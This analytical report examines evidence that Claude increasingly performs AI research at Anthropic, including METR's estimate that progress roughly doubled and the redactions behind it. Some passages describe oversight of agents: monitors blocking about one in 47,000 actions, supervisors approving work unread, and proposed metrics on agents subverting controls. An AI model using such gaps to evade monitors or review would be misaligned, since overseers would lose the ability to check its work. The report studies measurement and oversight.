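Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level (level 3) or above, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area. The 90% includes the 26% that Claude led, so at least 64% of the work was at exactly level 3, and less than 10% was below that.

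Some press reports made the two figures harder to understand. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates with staffers for about 90% of their work". Readers could take these for separate shares that add up to more than 100%.

The index covers engineering as well as research, so the 26% isn't the share of experiments that Claude thought of. Claude's debugging of the crashed training jobs would probably count as AI-led, even though it involved no research question. Most of the 26% is probably engineering and running experiments, since Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals.

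No work reached level 5, but that result depends partly on how the level is defined. Epoch AI calls a task autonomous if AI does it "end to end with little or no human involvement". Mint describes a stricter standard, under which AI would identify a problem, determine what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. An agent that repairs a fault without help after an engineer points it out might meet Epoch AI's standard but not Mint's. Rating whole categories can also hide exceptions. If AI did five of a category's 28 tasks entirely alone and people supervised the other 23, level 4 would be a reasonable rating for the category, but the results would not show the five autonomous tasks.

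### Agreement between Claude and the staff

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. They matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members gave the same level only 35% of the time.

Claude thus agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. This could happen if Claude gave roughly the consensus answer while individual people often departed from it. Suppose each person gives the consensus answer 59% of the time, independently of everyone else, and no two people make the same mistake. A rater who always gave the consensus answer would then agree with a person 59% of the time, and two people would agree with each other about 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), which matches Anthropic's two figures. In practice some mistakes would coincide, so the match is partly luck, but Claude could have got these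 results without knowing anything the staff don't.

A consensus can be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers, economists and machine-learning experts all expected AI to save time, but it slowed the developers down. If Anthropic's staff tend to forget the small corrections they make to Claude's work, they will overrate its role, and a model that rates the work from their Slack messages may do the same, so the two sets of ratings could agree and both be too high.

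Agreement within one level is an especially easy test to pass when most of the ratings are the same. If the categories in the check had the same mix of ratings as the whole index, someone who knew nothing about the work and answered "level 3" every time would have matched Claude exactly at least 64% of the time, more often than the staff did. That person would also have been within one level of nearly every rating, because nearly all the ratings are 2, 3 or 4. A more demanding check would report how often staff and Claude agreed that a category was at level 4 rather than level 3, since the 26% figure depends on that distinction. If they often differ by one level there, the true share could be well above or below 26%.

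Testing accuracy would require evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Researchers could read the complete session logs for a random sample of tasks and count how many decisions a person made and how many Claude made. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index.

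### Why a gradual change can look sudden

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could have come from gradual improvement. The index counts a category as led by AI only once it crosses a threshold, so progress below the threshold doesn't show, and many categories may approach it at the same time.

A simple model shows how steady improvement in AI can nearly double the share of categories it leads each month for the first few months. Each category has a hidden score for how much of the work AI does, and the scores follow a bell curve. In February the average score is 2.33 standard deviations below the line for "leads", which puts 1% of the categories above it. The average then rises by the same amount every month until, in August, it is 0.64 standard deviations below the line. Over those months the share above the line goes from 1% to 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%. After another six months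 at the same pace it would be about 85%, and then it would level off because few categories would be left to cross.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real distribution of scores, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows that a steep rise or a later flattening in the index would be poor evidence that Claude's improvement had sped up or slowed down. The same change would look smaller in the average level, which would have risen from about 3.01 to 3.26 if all the other work had stayed at level 3 throughout.

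The share can also miss progress, because a job may stay at level 3 even as Claude goes from doing a few large pieces of it under close direction to doing nearly all of them. At least 64% of Anthropic's work was at that level in August, so a lot of change in either direction could go unrecorded.

Still, the rise is too large to be explained only by where the line is drawn. Whatever the exact scores, the ratings by staff and Claude indicate that people directed nearly all of the company's work in February and had begun to hand over whole jobs in a substantial part of it by August.

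### What supervision means at level 4

At level 4 a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The protection or quality control this provides depends on how closely the person looks. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. An employee who did nothing but watch agents could therefore give each agent-hour ten minutes of attention. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

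A researcher in this position has to choose what to read, and might check the plan and final graph of an experiment but skip the code in between. That can be sensible if the code is usually right. But if the researcher approves the result without reading any of it, the work is close to level 5 in practice, even though it officially has a human supervisor. This is a realistic possibility, because developers at the company that He and colleagues studied handled much of their growing review load by approving changes without comment. A company could therefore move from "leads" to "autonomous" without installing a better model, since the difference depends on people's habits as well as on what AI can do.

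Anthropic also oversees its agents automatically. According to Raj, an online monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These monitors are meant to catch dangerous behaviour and wouldn't necessarily detect a badly designed experiment, so they can't replace the supervision that level 4 assumes.

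### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

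The definition leaves out a difficult part of research, which is turning a vague question into a well-defined task. "Under human direction" could also describe level 3 or level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, because a system collaborates if a researcher directs it at every step but leads if the researcher gives it the task and comes back two days later.

In OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If those hours measure how long a skilled person would need, as the days in the definition do, these tasks were considerably shorter than the ones an intern is supposed to handle. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too, but it does mean that "automated" research still involves human supervision.

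These figures don't show that either company is ahead. OpenAI's milestone describes what a system can do, and a company could reach it whether it used the system for 5% of its work or 50%. Anthropic's index describes how staff do their work, so it depends on which tasks they have and which ones they choose to hand over to AI.

The figure for human intervention can't be converted into a share of work led by AI either. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks. Agents complete 60 successfully from a high-level request, though a researcher corrects their course in 35 of those, and people do the other 40. On Epoch AI's scale, AI leads 60% of the work, because level 4 allows for corrections. By OpenAI's measure, 58% of successful tasks (35 of 60) needed human intervention, which makes the same laboratory seem much less automated.

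A comparison would need the same measure at both companies, preferably one that doesn't depend on how either company interprets words such as "leads". Campbell notes that Anthropic believes other laboratories could reproduce its method, but they would have to use the same rater, since each company's own model might give higher or lower ratings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that don't use ratings, such as how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share can be calculated from a company's accounts, and it should rise if agents take over work, because the company would spend relatively more on computers and less on salaries. But it would also rise if the company decided to train a bigger model.

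### Choosing the next step

Neither the index nor the intern milestone shows directly whether AI has good research judgement. AI does very well when someone else has set the goal and the way to score it. In one such test, which Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading much into the size of these multiples, because they depend on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison between models is fair.

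Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It examined real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then decided whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

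Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so winning more than half of these comparisons doesn't show that a model has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher picks one of two equally promising directions and it turns out to be a dead end. A model that chose at random would pick the other direction half the time, and would never do worse than the researcher.

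Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic used this set to check the judge for bias, and the result rules out a judge that simply prefers whatever an AI suggests. However, because Anthropic selected good human moves, this comparison is as unfair to the models as the first was to the people, and the coin-tossing model would never win it.

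The two results can be combined to ask how Claude would do over a whole session. Suppose, as a simplification, that every moment belongs to one of the two types, that Claude wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to go astray and 20% when the researcher is about to make a strong move, and that a fraction *q* of moments are of the second type. Claude then wins

0.64(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q*

of all comparisons. This falls below a half once *q* is greater than about 0.32. A researcher would therefore have to choose badly about two thirds of the time before Claude's judgement was better overall. If researchers chose well nine times out of ten, Claude would win about 24% of the comparisons.

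The increase from 51% to 64% is more informative than either percentage alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments and any unfairness in the selection affected them alike. With 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Another weakness is that the judge knew how the researcher's path had ended, but nobody had followed the path the model suggested. A proposal can look clever and still fail for a reason that only becomes clear after a day of work. The researchers were also using Claude in these sessions, so some of the detours may have started with Claude's advice. A better test would pick moments at random, follow both suggestions to the end, and have people judge the results without knowing which suggestion came from the model. It would take far more work, since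 someone would have to run every experiment twice.

Anthropic argues that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems, because major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Routine work is a large part of how models improve, which is a good reason not to dismiss the 26%. But fixing what breaks involves many small decisions about what to try next, and the comparison suggests that Claude still makes these worse than a researcher on a good day.

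### Research questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole projects instead of single steps. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

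Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The authors may also have judged the work harshly, since they had spent months on the same questions and had their own ideas of what a good answer looked like. However, they knew better than anyone which shortcuts would produce a convincing but worthless result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the failure is less likely to be specific to one company's model.

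The study also shows how a company could have a high share of AI-led work and still depend heavily on its researchers. The agents took each project from a question to a finished result, which is most of what level 4 requires of AI. Under Epoch AI's definition, a person still has to correct the agent's course and approve its output, and in both projects the people best placed to approve the work refused to do so.

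## Whether AI progress itself is speeding up

AI could lead a quarter of the work at an AI company without the company's models improving any faster, because something else, such as a shortage of computing power, might be holding progress back. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development rests on four premises:

1. AI does a large and rising share of the work of developing AI.
2. As a result, staff get more research and engineering done.
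3. More research and engineering makes AI models improve faster.
4. Better models then speed up the work again, so the gain compounds.

The published figures leave little doubt that AI does a large and rising share of the work, at least at Anthropic. Staff there reported in March 2026 that they were getting four times as much done, and they probably do get more done, though perhaps not that much. It is less clear how much faster the models improve as a result, and whether the gain compounds. If a company's pace doubles once and then stays the same, it makes ten years' progress at the old pace in five years, whereas if the gain compounds, the pace keeps rising.

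### Anthropic's case for compounding

Anthropic argued for all four premises in *When AI builds itself*. As evidence that progress has sped up, it points out that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. This trend can't show what caused the speedup, since a company can also improve its models faster by buying more computers or hiring more people.

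To show that AI is a cause of the speedup, Anthropic cites internal evidence that Claude does more and more of the work while people choose what to work on. Anthropic argues that even if this choice matters most and Claude never learns to make it well, a conservative reading "still implies compounding acceleration", because people who spend most of their time setting direction can each steer far more work. On its less conservative reading, models will acquire the research judgement they now lack, just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles.

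Amodei argued in an essay on 12 September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he named this as his first concern, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

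Anthropic's conservative reading supports a large gain but not a compounding one. Suppose setting direction used to take 5% of a researcher's time and AI now does everything else. The researcher can then steer 20 times as much work as before. But once people spend all their time on direction, faster AI can't raise that multiple. For the gain to keep growing, AI would have to take over some of the direction-setting too, or do the other 95% better as well as faster. Compounding therefore depends mostly on the less conservative reading, for which Anthropic has much less evidence.

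Anthropic also describes how the trend could stall. Its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which flatten after a steep rise. More computing power and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and chip factories or electricity grids may not expand fast enough. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve.

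### Research output and progress

Anthropic writes that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast a company can run experiments and how many it can run at once. This supports its view that routine work matters, but it also means that labour is only one input. If a researcher prepares experiments four times as fast but the company has no more computers to run them on, the experiments will soon queue up.

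A simple model shows how much this could matter:

progress = *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *C*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

*L* is effective labour, meaning the number of staff multiplied by the factor by which AI raises each person's output. *C* is the computing power available for research. Both are measured relative to an earlier period, so a result of 1 means models improve at the same rate as in that period. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with computing power. If *a* is 0.5 and effective labour rises fourfold while computing power stays the same, progress is 4<sup>0.5</sup>, or two, times as fast.

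| Value of *a* | Labour doubles | Labour rises fourfold | Labour rises twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 1.41 times | 1.86 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2 times | 3.46 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.83 times | 6.45 times |

Nobody knows the value of *a*, and it matters as much as the size of the productivity gain. If models were improving 1.9 times as fast, effective labour would have had to rise about 13-fold if *a* is 0.25, 3.6-fold if it is 0.5, or 2.4-fold if it is 0.75. A measured acceleration of that size would therefore fit both the highest staff estimates and some of the most cautious outside ones.

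The estimated speed-up also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. Staff surveys compare working with AI to working without it, but a measure of acceleration compares two periods, and people may have used AI in both. If AI made staff 1.25 times as productive in the earlier period and makes them four times as productive now, effective labour has risen 3.2-fold. With an *a* of 0.5, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast as in the earlier period.

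The model also assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing computing power. This is partly true. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or write training code that gets more out of the same chips, and Claude is very good at the last of these. But if labour and computing power are harder to exchange, the gain is smaller and has a ceiling. One formula for this case is

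progress = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*)

which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Fourfold labour then makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and even unlimited labour can't do better than double it. Chan and colleagues expect that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen the acceleration, but they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

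METR tried to measure the acceleration directly instead of deriving it from productivity. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's research and development from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its assessment on 5 November.

Extracts quoted by thezvi describe the access Anthropic gave METR. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models over the years, and figures for headcount, training compute (the computing power used to train models), lines of code and spending on agents. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the best informed at the company on measuring acceleration, met with it often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases,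 Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic has probably been improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 until then. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so analysts can follow progress over several years even though models eventually score close to 100% on any single test. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

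The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Allowing for this, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep and the 1.9 estimate too high. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic did, which would give less reason to doubt the 1.9 estimate.

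METR gives other reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic may have made less progress on "messy" tasks that are hard to define (NewsBreak, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*). Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison (Infobae). But the estimate could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

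The size of a speedup is also hard to measure with any index. If scores rise by ten points in one year and by 19 in the next, progress has become 1.9 times as fast only if a point represents as much improvement at the top of the scale as lower down, and there is no natural unit of capability to check this against. METR's figure is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up.

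### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this number very uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of training compute grew in both periods but the growth did not speed up. METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, although it puts little weight on what staff say about their own productivity. The twelvefold average from October was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

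Ruling out training compute doesn't show that AI was responsible. More staff, more computing power for experiments or an unusually good run of ideas could also have contributed. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It had data on headcount and on which employees produced which advances, so it could presumably weigh some of these causes, but the public sees mostly its judgement.

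Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. This supports another of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. A finding that no model can replace a researcher is therefore weak evidence that progress has not accelerated.

If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is close to Anthropic's own estimates. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 did not claim that AI had caused a sustained doubling of progress, and thezvi gives its estimate as at least 1.5 times. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR explains that its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's 1.9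 is compatible with the Opus 5.5 estimate because METR attributes only part of the 1.9 to AI.

The unreleased models greatly affect how the trend looks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. From the released models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise improved its models at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They make it much less likely, but outsiders can't test them.

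### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

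According to Infobae, METR says that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal and that the assessment is not transparent about the evidence. The redacted pages might not settle the matter, because much of the evidence in them had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together.

Apart from METR's judgement, the main available evidence is an index that gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and staff opinions, which METR considers very weak evidence. This makes some acceleration likely but does not establish a doubling. The redacted evidence may well have been stronger. Thezvi believes METR is hinting at this, and an explanation of what makes research faster is the kind of information a company would most want to keep from competitors.

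METR's judgement is worth taking seriously. It accepts no payment for its assessments, and its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. Because the result surprised the team, it is less likely to come from wishful thinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling. NewsBreak mentions disagreements within the team, and Brinsa writes that "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment judged the doubling likely.

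In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding methods. It is less convincing for withholding conclusions about how close the company is to running out of data or computing power, although even those could help a competitor decide what to buy.

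### Whether the gain compounds

AI can keep speeding up its own progress only if it speeds up research by more than research gets harder. Suppose that going from one generation of models to the next takes 12 months. Each new generation makes research 1.4 times as fast, but the one after it needs 1.2 times as much research because people have already found the easier ideas. The next three generations then take 10.3 months (12 × 1.2 / 1.4), 8.8 months and 7.6 months. If each generation instead needs 1.6 times as much research as the last, and AI speeds up research by the same amount as before, they take 13.7, 15.7 and 17.9 months, so progress slows down.

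Whether progress speeds up also depends on the exponent *a*. If each generation doubles effective labour while computing power stays the same, research becomes 1.41 times as fast when *a* is 0.5, which more than offsets a 1.2-fold increase in difficulty. When *a* is 0.25, research becomes only 1.19 times as fast, and progress slowly loses speed. Companies also keep buying computers, which can keep progress fast for years even if the feedback from AI is too weak to sustain itself. While that spending continues, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the feedback is self-sustaining.

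METR's comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 can't distinguish a one-time gain from one that compounds, because both would produce a steeper average rise in the second period. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see the pace increase several times while computing power grew at a steady rate. About a year of data on a handful of models is too little for that.

METR instead looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence of major limits on algorithmic improvements, training compute, computing power for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these conclusions. The claim that the gain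 compounds therefore has the least public support of the four premises.

Even without bottlenecks, a company may not accelerate further if each improvement takes more work than the last. McCandlish also notes that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Some commentators still expect the pace to keep rising. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation would put fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's forecast has the same weakness as Anthropic's index, which can climb steeply even while AI improves at a constant rate.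 These dates are possible, but they are extrapolated from curves whose recent shape nobody can yet explain with confidence.

### Reasons to report high or low figures

A company that sells coding agents benefits from reporting high figures for its own use of them, because customers hope for similar results. Investors may also pay more for a company that seems to be pulling ahead. KSL reported in early November that Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest share offering ever. High figures also support Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, whatever his reasons for making it.

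But high figures can also cause trouble for a company by alarming regulators and the public, encouraging competitors to copy its methods, or showing that it has reached a threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much the wording can matter. In the public version, Brinsa reports, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up was above two.

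METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's wording was not false, and the company had a reason to round down because it believed the estimate was too high. But readers of the public version could not have known how close to two the company thought the acceleration was.

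The difference affected how people judged the company's safety. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, as the company had said, but those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of how fast progress is and where the company stands against that policy.

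### Independent measurement

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that would make such disputes easier to settle. Companies would track their number of researchers and how they divide computing power among different uses, as well as how researchers divide their time and what share of spending goes to capital. If researchers knew how much labour and computing power went into each year's progress at several companies, they could begin to estimate *a* in the labour and compute model instead of assuming it.

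Other metrics concern oversight, such as which high-stakes decisions AI takes part in, what agents have permission to do, how often they subvert instructions or controls, and how many errors reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable and that combinations are more informative. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-written research rose, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone. They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. AI could double the pace of well-specified tasks without doubling the pace of safety work, whose results are harder to measure.

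They suggest a partial answer to McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap. Companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. These totals could show that progress is accelerating without revealing how any one company did it. But they would hide differences between companies, and governments would still need a way to check each company's figures. Third parties can already estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, but much less precisely.

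Toner and colleagues have likewise called for better indicators than the voluntary releases outsiders now depend on. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the unredacted assessment, but they would need technical help to interpret evidence that left METR's researchers unsure.

Outsiders can also work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to tools and systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the work that led to the November assessment. The embedded evaluators can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories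 of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

These terms are much stronger than those of the November assessment, in which Anthropic could remove anything that was not public. They would make it harder for the company to withhold an unwelcome conclusion. The amount of new evidence about acceleration made public would depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the exception for model details, which may cover some of the methods that speed up its research. METR would still depend on Anthropic for access. Evaluators at one company also can't show whether the whole industry is accelerating. That would require several developers to admit them and let them measure the same things.
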